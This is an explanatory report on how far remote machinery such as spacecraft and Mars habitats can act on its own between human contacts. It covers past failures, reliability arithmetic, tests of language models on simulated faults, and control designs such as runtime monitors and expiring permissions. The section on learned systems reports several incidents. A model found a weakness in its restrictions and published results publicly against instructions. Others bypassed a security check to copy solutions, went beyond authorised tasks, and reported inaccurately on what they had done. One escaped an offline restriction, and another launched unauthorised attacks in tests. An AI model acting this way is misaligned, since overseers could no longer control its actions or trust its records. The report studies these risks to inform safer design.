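The measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than its design allowed for, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. At about 01:43, the planned landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as it should have been at touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A fall from 5 kilometres on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly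 450 kilometres an hour.

The cliff explains only about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The estimate may already have been wrong before the lander reached the rim, or it may have drifted further once the software had no measurements to correct it.

The lander was in contact with Tokyo almost without delay, but this did not help because the descent appeared to match the plan until the scheduled landing time. By then it was probably too late, because covering the last 5 kilometres at less than 1 metre per second would have taken over 80 minutes, and the fuel did not last that long.

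People had a much better chance of catching the problem before launch. ispace completed its critical design review, a formal check of the detailed design, in February 2021 and changed the landing site afterward. It ran numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately reproduce the terrain along the new route. A simulation with the crater rim in the right place could have revealed the problem nearly two years before the flight.

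The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed, since an uncorrected false reading could also cause a crash. Its weakness was that the software kept rejecting the sensor's readings. After Hitomi, JAXA advised its other missions not to let a spacecraft ignore its star tracker for long periods. The same principle applies to a lander, though it has much less time. A broken sensor often gives erratic readings, whereas a working one passing over a cliff gives one jump followed by consistent readings. Software could start using the sensor again after enough consistent readings, preferably with a terrain map or second sensor to confirm them.

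This would give the software slightly more autonomy, since it would have to reconsider its own decision. Letting people decide might also have worked at the Moon, but not at Mars, if controllers could see the rejected readings and had practised overriding the filter.

### A safe mode that worked

NASA's New Horizons probe was ten days from Pluto on 4 July 2015 when its main computer became overloaded. The computer was compressing old images to free up memory while storing the commands for the flyby. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, put the probe into safe mode and sent a signal to Earth.

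NASA found no fault in the New Horizons probe's hardware or software and blamed a timing flaw in the commands people had sent. A signal took four and a half hours to travel between Earth and the probe. The table combines the contact times in NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly* with the recovery described in Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an excerpt from a book co-written by Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist.

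| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, about 9:24 a.m. (calculated) | The probe stops transmitting from its main computer |
| 4 July, 1:54 p.m. | Controllers lose the signal |
| 4 July, 3:15 p.m. | Controllers receive a signal from the backup computer |
| 5 July, about 3:15 a.m. | They send the first recovery commands |
| 5 July, midday | They learn that normal communication is back, with data rates 100 times higher |
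| 6 July | They learn that the main computer is running again |
| 7 July | They finish restoring the flyby files, with four hours to spare |

By the time controllers lost the signal, the probe had already been in safe mode for hours. Safe mode kept it stable but did not restore the mission. The switch between computers had erased the flyby commands from the main computer, along with supporting files the team had been sending since December. Nobody had ever switched the probe back to its main computer in flight, so controllers also had to write and test a procedure for that.

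The flyby commands were due to start at about 12:24 p.m. on 7 July, 69 hours after contact resumed. The team had time for only three exchanges with the probe, and signal travel took 27 of the 69 hours. They spent much of the rest testing commands on two simulators. They had the second because Stern had earlier worried about relying on one. Without it, the recovery would have taken days longer.

They also gave up the other observations planned for those days. Lakdawalla (2015) reported in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. Nearly all of the lost observations were less valuable than later ones from closer range. The exception, according to Nautilus, was a last wide search for small moons, which the team could not repeat.

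If the overload had happened two days later, safe mode would have protected the probe just as well, but the time left before the flyby commands were due to start would have been shorter than the 27 hours of signal travel. The probe could not slow down, and it covered about 280,000 miles during each nine-hour exchange.

For this reason, the team had planned a different response for the flyby. Lakdawalla reports that in "encounter mode" the computer would respond to a fault by restarting and returning to its timetable, which would take about seven minutes. The team scheduled each of the most important observations twice, more than seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not ruin both. More autonomy made sense during the flyby because waiting would have defeated the mission's main purpose, whereas on 4 July people still had time to investigate.

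Reviewers might have prevented the overload by simulating the image compression and the command storage together beforehand. NASA described the flaw as hard to detect, so the need for this test was probably less obvious than the need to check Hitomi's thruster settings. Software that postponed the compression until the commands were safely stored might also have prevented the overload.

### Commanding a machine whose state has changed

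The New Horizons team used telemetry to find out what had changed before they planned the recovery. If they had assumed that only the interrupted upload was missing and resent just the main flyby commands, the probe would have lacked the supporting files it needed to run them.

A command is safe only if the machine is in the state people expect. Suppose a ship at Mars has two cooling pumps and loses contact for two weeks during a solar conjunction. Pump A fails, so the software switches to pump B. An onboard log records the change, but newer entries overwrite the record before contact resumes. Engineers see a normal temperature and go ahead with an old plan to turn off pump B for a test. The command would have been harmless two weeks earlier, but now it stops the cooling.

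People on site can cause the same problem. A technician at an Arctic mine might bypass a faulty sensor during a satellite outage and forget to record the change, leaving engineers elsewhere to monitor a meaningless reading. The workers who walked up to driverless trucks in the Pilbara also misjudged the machines' state, despite standing next to them.

Long signal delays create a smaller version of this problem even without an outage. At Mars's greatest distance, at least 44 minutes pass between a machine sending data and receiving a command based on it, plus the time people take to decide. The machine's condition can change during that time. At Pluto, the gap was at least nine hours.

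Checking a machine's entire state would reduce the risk, but downloading its full memory over a slow link can take hours. Operators therefore tend to rely on summaries and their own records, which may leave out a setting that has changed. On Mars Global Surveyor, two copies of the antenna setting differed for some time before operators found the mismatch in a full memory readout.

More autonomy can make this kind of mistake more likely, because when a machine changes its own configuration more often, people have more changes to learn about. It is safer if the machine keeps a protected record of each change and people read that record before they send the machine anything else.

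### Why the cases give no failure rate

Three of these four spacecraft were lost, but that proportion doesn't show how often autonomous systems fail. Space agencies investigate when they lose a spacecraft, while a successful automatic response may get only a line in an operations log. Even the New Horizons recovery is well known mainly because it happened so close to Pluto. Lakdawalla notes that the probe had entered safe mode before, and those earlier events attracted far less attention.

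Many harmless events can precede a failure that is investigated, as happened with Hitomi. JAXA found 19 earlier occasions when a star tracker had lost its lock on the stars or marked its own data as invalid. It attributed four of them to the same shortage of bright stars as on 26 March. The satellite survived all 19, but the star tracker problem was still unsolved when JAXA began leaving the satellite unmonitored after turns, and the control team had not properly reported it to the institute's safety staff.

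Counting only losses also misses errors that never cause harm. Nobody would have noticed that Hitomi's thruster settings were wrong if its wheels had never reached their limit. Other spacecraft may have finished their missions with similar mistakes in memory, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them.

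## What new risks do learned AI systems bring when supervision is intermittent?

The software on Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could work out afterwards why it acted as it did. A learned system's behaviour depends instead on numbers that a computer adjusted while training on examples. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has billions of these numbers. Engineers can test how a learned system responds to a particular fault, but they cannot list in advance what it will do in every situation.

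The main reason to use a learned AI system is that nobody can write rules for an unforeseen fault. Spacecraft have traditionally relied on fixed limits and predefined fault trees, which link symptoms to possible causes, according to *Space AI* (2025). Simple learned programs can add to these by recognising normal readings and flagging unusual ones. A language model can also suggest what has gone wrong and what to do about it, even if the fault is not on any list.

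A language model may give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence that the model will succeed again than it would be for a system with fixed responses.

### How errors add up between contacts

Suppose software on a ship at Mars makes ten decisions a day, and the Sun blocks the link for three weeks. Nobody on Earth can review any of the 210 decisions until contact resumes. If each decision has the same probability *r* of being right, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, then:

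*chance of no errors in n decisions = rⁿ*

| Reliability per decision | 1 day (10 decisions) | 1 week (70 decisions) | 3 weeks (210 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 81% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98% |

At 99% reliability, the software would make about two errors in three weeks. Daily checks might not reduce that number, but people could correct each error within a day. With no contact during those weeks, an error would go uncorrected for ten and a half days on average.

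An early error can also undermine later decisions. If the software misdiagnoses a healthy pump as faulty and the crew installs the last spare, every later decision about cooling starts with fewer options and a false record. Similar problems may arise with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed that these agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing single steps.

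Showing that software is reliable enough takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it decides correctly at least 99.9% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 test decisions in a row without an error, and the tests would have to resemble the decisions the software will face.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors usually are not. Two systems can both be right 99% of the time but fail in different patterns. One makes errors at random, so it has a 12% chance of getting through three weeks, or 210 decisions, without any. The other fails only in dust storms, which fill one three-week period in every hundred. It has a 99% chance of getting through three weeks without an error, but during a storm period it gets all 210 decisions wrong.

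Actual models fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had varied success on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only with the last group.

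Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If Perseverance picks an uninteresting rock, it wastes a few laser shots, whereas one automatic thruster firing probably destroyed Hitomi. A single reliability figure doesn't reflect this difference.

### Three language models and ten faults

In March 2026, de Curtò and colleagues published a test of language models as onboard decision-makers, alongside their Autonomy Necessity Score. They wrote ten scenarios based on their student mission designs, such as a clock drifting in a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter and a power shortage on a Titan buoy. Each scenario included the signal delay, how fast events would unfold, a numerical description of the fault and a fixed list of options. The model had to return a decision, its reasoning and its confidence from 0 to 1.

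Three models each received all ten scenarios three times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 180 queries. At the lower setting, the majority answer was right in eight scenarios for Llama-3.3-70B, six for Qwen3-A22B and five for DeepSeek-V3.

In the clock scenario, Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the drift at once. They should have tolerated it, because the correction would take eight minutes and use more observing time than it was worth. In the Titan scenario, DeepSeek chose to continue all the buoy's scientific work despite a 10% power shortfall, which might put the buoy at risk.

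The models' confidence was almost no help in detecting their errors. It averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong, and in the clock scenario the two models that were wrong had a confidence of 0.92. This is a serious problem at a remote site. *Space AI* favours having onboard systems handle familiar faults and refer ambiguous ones to people, but a system that is equally confident about both cannot identify which ones to refer.

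De Curtò and colleagues recommend majority voting instead of relying on confidence. This would probably help little, because their accuracy figures already use a majority of three answers. At the lower randomness setting, repeated answers agreed about 99% of the time, so a model that was wrong once was usually wrong again. A vote among the three models would also have failed on the clock, because two of them made the same mistake.

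Ten scenarios are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of possible faults, a score of eight out of ten would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%. The 180 queries do not narrow this range, because they repeat the same ten questions. Even if the true accuracy is 80%, a model would have about a one in three chance of choosing correctly in all five of the urgent faults that a Mars crew might expect, based on the space station's record.

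The scenarios were also one-sided, because the most cautious option was wrong in every one. De Curtò and colleagues compared the models with a rule that always picks that option, and the rule scored 0%. They take this as evidence that the models add value. But caution was right for New Horizons ten days before it flew past Pluto, and a fair test would include cases like that.

The claim that such models are fast enough for a spacecraft is weaker still. The paper reports that all 180 queries finished within two seconds, averaging 1.96 seconds, but the models ran on a cloud service. Those times are little evidence of how fast the models would run on a spacecraft's own computer, and the spacecraft could not reach the cloud service during an outage. The team plans to test at least 30 scenarios and have experts check the answers.

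### One fault tested 480 times

A stronger study, *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, September 2026), simulated a small underwater vehicle in which a weight slips forward and pulls the nose down. The fault was based on real incidents, including one in which a battery shifted inside a research vehicle. Existing software could detect that such a vehicle was behaving abnormally but could not identify the cause.

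In one design, conventional software controls the vehicle and calls a language model only when something goes wrong. The model receives sensor readings and an engineering reference, ranks the possible causes, and writes a new mission that either continues or aborts. To abort, the vehicle drops a weight and floats up.

The weight slipped by either 5 millimetres, which the vehicle's tail fins could counteract, or 50, which they could not. It slipped while the vehicle was either descending or cruising at a constant depth. Four models were tested on each combination 30 times, with varying amounts of engineering guidance. GPT-5.5 was the only leading commercial model, and the others were small enough to run on a desktop graphics card.

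| Model | Small shift, cruising: continued | Small shift, descending: continued | Large shift, cruising: aborted | Large shift, descending: aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| gemma4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each column shows the share of correct decisions. GPT-5.5 has the best average, about 79%, but the worst score of the four in the last column, where it failed to abort in two-thirds of the trials. The vehicle was supposed to be pointing down and descending at that stage, which partly hid the fault. gemma4 averaged only 50% because it always aborted, but it would never have lost the vehicle by failing to abort. An owner who could accept abandoning a mission but not losing the vehicle might prefer the less accurate model.

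Finding the cause and making the right decision were separate skills. GPT-5.5 included the shifted weight among its top three causes in 85 to 90% of trials, depending on how much guidance it had. nemotron did so in 60 to 78% of trials but aborted almost regardless of how serious the fault was. gpt-oss rarely found the cause, often settling early on a broken fin as the explanation, yet it made the best decisions of the three small models. Halba and colleagues argue that a correct action without a sound diagnosis gives less assurance that the model will handle the next fault correctly.

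The results cover one type of fault on one simulated vehicle. Both shifts tested were well below the size at which the fins can no longer compensate, which is between 24 and 40 millimetres depending on speed, so harder cases remain untested. The models also had only one attempt and could not request another reading.

Hardware is also a problem. The small models typically took between 45 seconds and about four minutes to answer. Running even a small model on a compact computer can more than double the idle power use of an efficient vehicle of this kind. GPT-5.5, which had the best average, runs in a data centre, so a vehicle under the ice could not carry it.

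Learned systems have done better at narrower jobs. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that helps people find faults in spacecraft power systems. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and took about 49 seconds on average. According to the paper, this is good enough for most common faults, which are also the ones that fixed rules handle best.

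### Managing a task and managing it dependably

METR measures reliability more broadly. It gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%.

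GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's figures. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of more than five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the ratio between GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons still held, the 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. However, the 12-hour estimate has an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

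Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR says that a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can run a site unsupervised for 12 hours. A thousand one-hour problems also count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Looking after a habitat through a conjunction mostly consists of many short tasks, so the number of decisions matters more than the horizon, which is more relevant to a single long repair.

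Success rates on real work are also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming.

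Naam argues from this kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, particularly at 80% success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work done at the research institute Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

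METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train models most easily on work that a computer can check at once, such as code. It is much harder to train a model to decide whether to install a printed impeller with small holes, because it may be months before anyone knows whether the decision was right.

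### A model that would not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of an agent working for long periods. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long stretches, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then let some staff use it under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their test environment, but a newer model often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for publication. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then published the results on a public website.

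OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

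In one of the actions the monitor missed, the model was trying to clear some jammed processes and issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. In an office, someone would have restarted the machine if the command had run. On an uncrewed ship at Mars, a program that shut down every system it controlled to clear one fault could do a great deal of damage before anyone knew.

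OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training improved this. Intermittent oversight makes this weakness more serious because the model has to remember instructions for longer without a reminder. All of this evidence comes from runs lasting hours or days on office computers. There is no comparable evidence for a model left alone for weeks with physical equipment.

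### Pursuing the wrong target

Engineers train and instruct a system using something they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. In another case that OpenAI describes, a model asked to solve a problem discovered that other systems had already submitted solutions. Copying one might have earned the same score as solving the problem, and the model tried to obtain the existing solutions instead, getting round a security check in the process.

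Such behaviour is common enough that METR checks its test runs for it, first automatically and then with several human reviewers. The blogger thezvi thinks it persists in newer models, writing in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This assessment is based partly on other users' reactions.

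Something similar could plausibly happen with machinery. Suppose a learned controller has to keep the carbon dioxide reading in a habitat below a limit. It might learn to direct fresh air at the sensor because that uses the least power, while the air in the sleeping quarters gets worse. A fixed controller can also have a badly chosen target, but it has only a few responses, which an engineer can check individually. People living in the habitat would probably notice stuffy air or headaches, but if it were empty, operators would see an excellent reading at every contact.

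### Going beyond what people authorised

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

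Another improvement was that the model was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A remote site would face a harder version of the same choice. Operators want software to keep looking for a solution when they are out of contact, but that is also when it would be most dangerous for the software to find one they would have forbidden.

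OpenAI planned to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model and train it with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), but thezvi finds that it still often drifts beyond its task.

The inaccurate reports may be the larger problem for remote machinery. Engineers who regain contact after a conjunction may have little information beyond what the system recorded. If a learned system writes that record and leaves out a change, a routine command could do harm, as in the example of the two cooling pumps.

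Even with a perfect link, people can take hours to step in. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training bypassed a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. At Mars's greatest distance, signal travel would add about 44 minutes to such a response. During a conjunction, the alert could take two weeks to reach anyone.

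### Meeting unfamiliar conditions

A learned system is most dependable in situations like those in its training, but remote sites tend to produce unfamiliar ones as equipment ages, crews improvise repairs, and faults combine. Even a small change in the situation can alter how a system responds. Halba and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 aborted every time when the weight slipped far forward during the cruise, but only a third of the time when the same thing happened during the descent.

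Longer and more complicated missions pose a similar difficulty. In *LLMSat*, Maranto (2024) had a language model control a spacecraft in the computer game Kerbal Space Program, and it planned less well as the missions became more complex. Models have improved enormously since, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its tasks are mostly software, so good results on them are little evidence that a model can handle a physical fault such as a corroded valve.

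Engineers would want a learned system mainly to handle faults that nobody foresaw, but they can test it only on faults that somebody has thought of. Halba and colleagues partly avoided this problem by not telling the model the cause of the fault, so that it had to work from symptoms, but they still had to choose the fault themselves.

### Behaving differently when tested

A test is a poor guide to how a system will behave in use if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. The model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some of these runs, it had been told that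 anything not listed was off limits. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that an action was out of bounds and then justified it as harmless.

AISI noted that signs of being in a simulation might have influenced some of this behaviour, and that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off. If the model was less careful because the targets looked fake, the result exaggerates the danger. Other tests might understate the danger if a model behaves better because it is clearly being evaluated. AISI's results do not separate these explanations, so they show that the model broke the rules of the exercise but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

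Nearly all of a spacecraft's testing before launch takes place in simulation, so a model that has been through thousands of simulated faults might treat a real one at Mars as another exercise. Regular communication blackouts would also make it clear to the model when nobody can intervene. None of the tests described here examined whether a model behaves differently during a blackout, although engineers could simulate one cheaply on Earth.

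### Small models, different risks

The worst breaches of authority came from large models in data centres, with internet access and many tools. An isolated machine would probably run a much smaller model and give it fewer ways to act. That model might be less able to get around its restrictions, like OpenAI's earlier models, which tried to and gave up. But the small models in the underwater study were worse at finding the cause of a fault, and two of them abandoned nearly every mission that could have continued.

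The most likely near-term problem is therefore ordinary misjudgement. A small onboard model might misread a sensor, then waste a spare part or end a mission that was going well. The risk of a model exceeding its authority would grow if better hardware allowed larger models on board. That risk could arise sooner at an Arctic mine or on an offshore platform, where a satellite or cable link can already connect the machinery to the most capable models while their human supervisors are asleep.

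## How can an isolated system's authority be limited in advance?

If a fault appears while a machine is out of contact, the machine can act on its own diagnosis or wait for people to check it. Acting risks a wrong repair, while waiting gives the fault time to do damage. Whoever sets the limits on the machine's authority has to choose between these risks before knowing what the fault will be.

### When acting is better than waiting

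Suppose a wrong action does 100 units of harm, and so does a fault that nobody treats in time. The onboard software misdiagnoses 5% of faults. People on Earth always find the right answer, but the fault may become fatal before that answer arrives. The time until a fault becomes fatal is random and averages 10 hours.

Acting at once has an expected cost of 5% of 100, or 5. If the software waits *t* hours, the chance that the fault becomes fatal in that time is 1 − e^(−t/10), and the expected cost is 100 times that chance. The two costs are equal when:

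*100 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) = 5*

*t = −10 × ln(0.95) = 0.513 hours, or about 31 minutes*

The software should act if the answer will take longer than 31 minutes. At Mars, an answer that needs 15 minutes of diagnosis takes 23 minutes at the shortest delay and 63 at the longest. The same software should therefore wait for advice when Mars is close, but act alone once the one-way delay exceeds about 8 minutes.

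The response-time rule compares two fixed times. Here the fault has no fixed deadline, so the choice also depends on what each mistake would cost. In general, the break-even wait is:

*t = −m × ln(1 − pW/F)*

where *m* is the average time until the fault becomes fatal, *p* is the chance of misdiagnosis, *W* is the cost of a wrong action and *F* is the cost of an untreated fault. The table changes one input at a time.

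| Change to the example | Act if the answer will take longer than |
|---|---|
| None | 31 minutes |
| A wrong action can be undone at a cost of 10 | About 3 minutes |
| The software misdiagnoses 20% of faults | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| A wrong action costs 500 | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| A wrong action costs 2,000 | Never act |
| The fault takes 1,000 hours on average to become fatal | 51 hours |

If the software can undo a wrong repair with little loss, it should hardly ever wait for Earth. The figure stays at about 3 minutes even if the original fault continues after a wrong repair and may still become fatal. If a wrong action would be 20 times as bad as the fault, the software should not act however long the silence lasts.

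The 5% is the hardest input to justify. Engineers can estimate it for familiar faults but not for unforeseen ones, and when de Curtò and colleagues tested language models, the models' confidence was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right. Engineers can much more easily judge in advance which actions can be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing human decisions at defined points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

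### Safe modes, and when stopping is dangerous

A safe mode is a third choice, because it slows a fault without trying to cure it. The last row of the table shows that if entering safe mode has no drawbacks and makes the fault develop 100 times more slowly, the software can wait about two days for advice instead of half an hour.

A spacecraft entering safe mode typically switches off whatever it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps the remaining equipment warm and points an antenna at Earth. Each step should depend on as little as possible. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009), a guide for uncrewed satellites near Earth, points out that an identical backup does not help against a design error, because both units have it. One remedy is to do the same job with different equipment. For instance, a satellite could estimate its rough orientation from an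 Earth sensor and a magnetometer until its normal method works again.

People also need to check the settings that only safe mode uses. Wrong ones helped to destroy both Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor.

Stopping is safe only if the machine can stay stopped for as long as contact might be lost. A solar-powered rover can safely park on the Moon at noon, but the Sun will set about a week later and the rover may freeze. An empty habitat can stop its experiments but not its heating. A capsule cannot stop during re-entry, and for that phase Eurasia Review suggests rejecting invalid inputs and following contingency plans that engineers have already tested. Designers therefore need a separate safe state for each phase of a mission, and sometimes a second one for when the first is no longer safe.

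### Timers that act on silence

A spacecraft that receives no commands may have a broken receiver, or Earth may have sent nothing. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer that resets with every valid command. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as an onboard fault and tries to restore contact, usually by switching to a backup receiver and then to a different antenna.

In April 1978, controllers busy with another problem sent no commands to the Voyager 2 probe for a week. A timer that measured the time since the last command ran out, and the software responded as if the main receiver had failed by switching to the backup. The backup had a fault that kept it from following changes in the signal's frequency. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed permanently. Controllers had to wait about another week for the timer to run out again and reconnect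 the backup. They then learned to adjust their transmission frequency to suit it. The timer had caused an unnecessary switch, but without it the probe would have stayed on a dead receiver.

The timer's length is a compromise between false alarms and slow responses to real failures. A seven-day timer would run out halfway through a two-week solar conjunction, when nothing is wrong. Operators can extend it beforehand to 24 days, which covers the conjunction and a ten-day margin, but then a receiver that fails on the first day will stay in use for more than three weeks. In a sensible design, the system tries reversible steps first, such as changing receivers, and takes drastic ones only after several attempts have failed.

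### Simple controllers that overrule complex ones

Engineers can let a learned program run equipment without fully trusting it if a simpler program can take over in time. This is called runtime assurance. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, has three parts, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021):

1. A complex controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the equipment.
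2. A backup controller continuously works out a safe response.
3. A monitor watches for an imminent breach of the safety limits and switches control to the backup.

Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground, works this way. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, will keep the equipment within its limits from then on.

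Suppose a learned program manages power in an empty lunar habitat, where the water pipes must stay above 0°C. Without heating, the habitat cools by 2 degrees an hour. The backup is a plain heater that takes an hour to stop the fall, and the monitor checks the temperature every half hour. The temperature could drop 1 degree before the next check and another 2 while the heater warms up, so the monitor has to switch to the heater at 3°C or above.

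The heater also needs power. If it uses one kilowatt and the Sun will not rise for ten days, the monitor must stop the learned program from using the last 240 kilowatt-hours of battery charge. If the monitor limited only temperature, the program could drain the battery and leave the backup with no power for the heater.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that a backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Designers can therefore use better backups that are too complex to prove safe in advance, but they must rely more heavily on the checks.

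Runtime assurance has limits. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that this protection is lost if the operating system fails and stops the backup or the monitor. A second copy of a learned program is also a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that such programs tend to share design faults, so the backup should work differently.

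The monitor also depends on its sensors. The ispace lander had a check on its altimeter that rejected the correct reading. Finally, a monitor can enforce a limit on temperature or distance, but engineers cannot easily write a limit that catches a mistaken diagnosis. After such a mistake, the program could needlessly use up the last spare pump while every reading stayed normal.

### Permissions that expire

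Eurasia Review proposes that a mission's permissions should specify in advance where a craft may go, which kinds of action it may take, which reserves it must not touch, how it may recover from problems and which decisions need fresh approval. For example, a rover that has lost and recovered its position may continue along its approved route, but it may not enter an area whose hazards nobody has assessed, because recovering its position does not give it a new task.

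Permissions should also lapse when the facts behind them may have changed. People might approve an experiment because a test showed that the batteries were healthy, but a month later that test is weak support for running the experiment.

However, the act-or-wait calculation points the other way for emergencies. The longer the software still has to wait for an answer, the stronger the case for acting. One solution is to narrow the permissions for optional work while keeping or even widening those for protection. For an empty habitat on Mars, the limits might look like this:

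| Time since last contact | Optional work | Protective action |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Full timetable | Isolate leaks and switch to backups |
| Days 2 to 7 | Only work that the software can undo | The same |
| After day 7 | None | The same, plus the emergency battery reserve if a fault would probably become fatal before contact returns |

The numbers are illustrative, but the distinction between time elapsed and time remaining matters. On day 13 of a two-week conjunction, the system's information is old but help is a day away, so a slow fault can wait. In an unexpected outage, nobody knows how much time remains, so the limits have to cover a range of possible durations.

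A separate program should enforce the limits, using a clock that the controlled program cannot change. Otherwise a learned system could extend its own authority, by mistake or to finish a task. Hogan describes another simple barrier, in which a hazardous action needs two commands, "arm" and "execute". If only people can send "arm", the machine cannot take the action alone. This suits actions that should never happen without approval, but it would be disastrous for an action that might be needed to save the ship.

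### What to do when contact returns

When contact returns, the craft and its controllers may be working from different information. Eurasia Review therefore treats reconnection as a safety event in its own right and recommends that the two agree on the current situation before any important new command takes effect.

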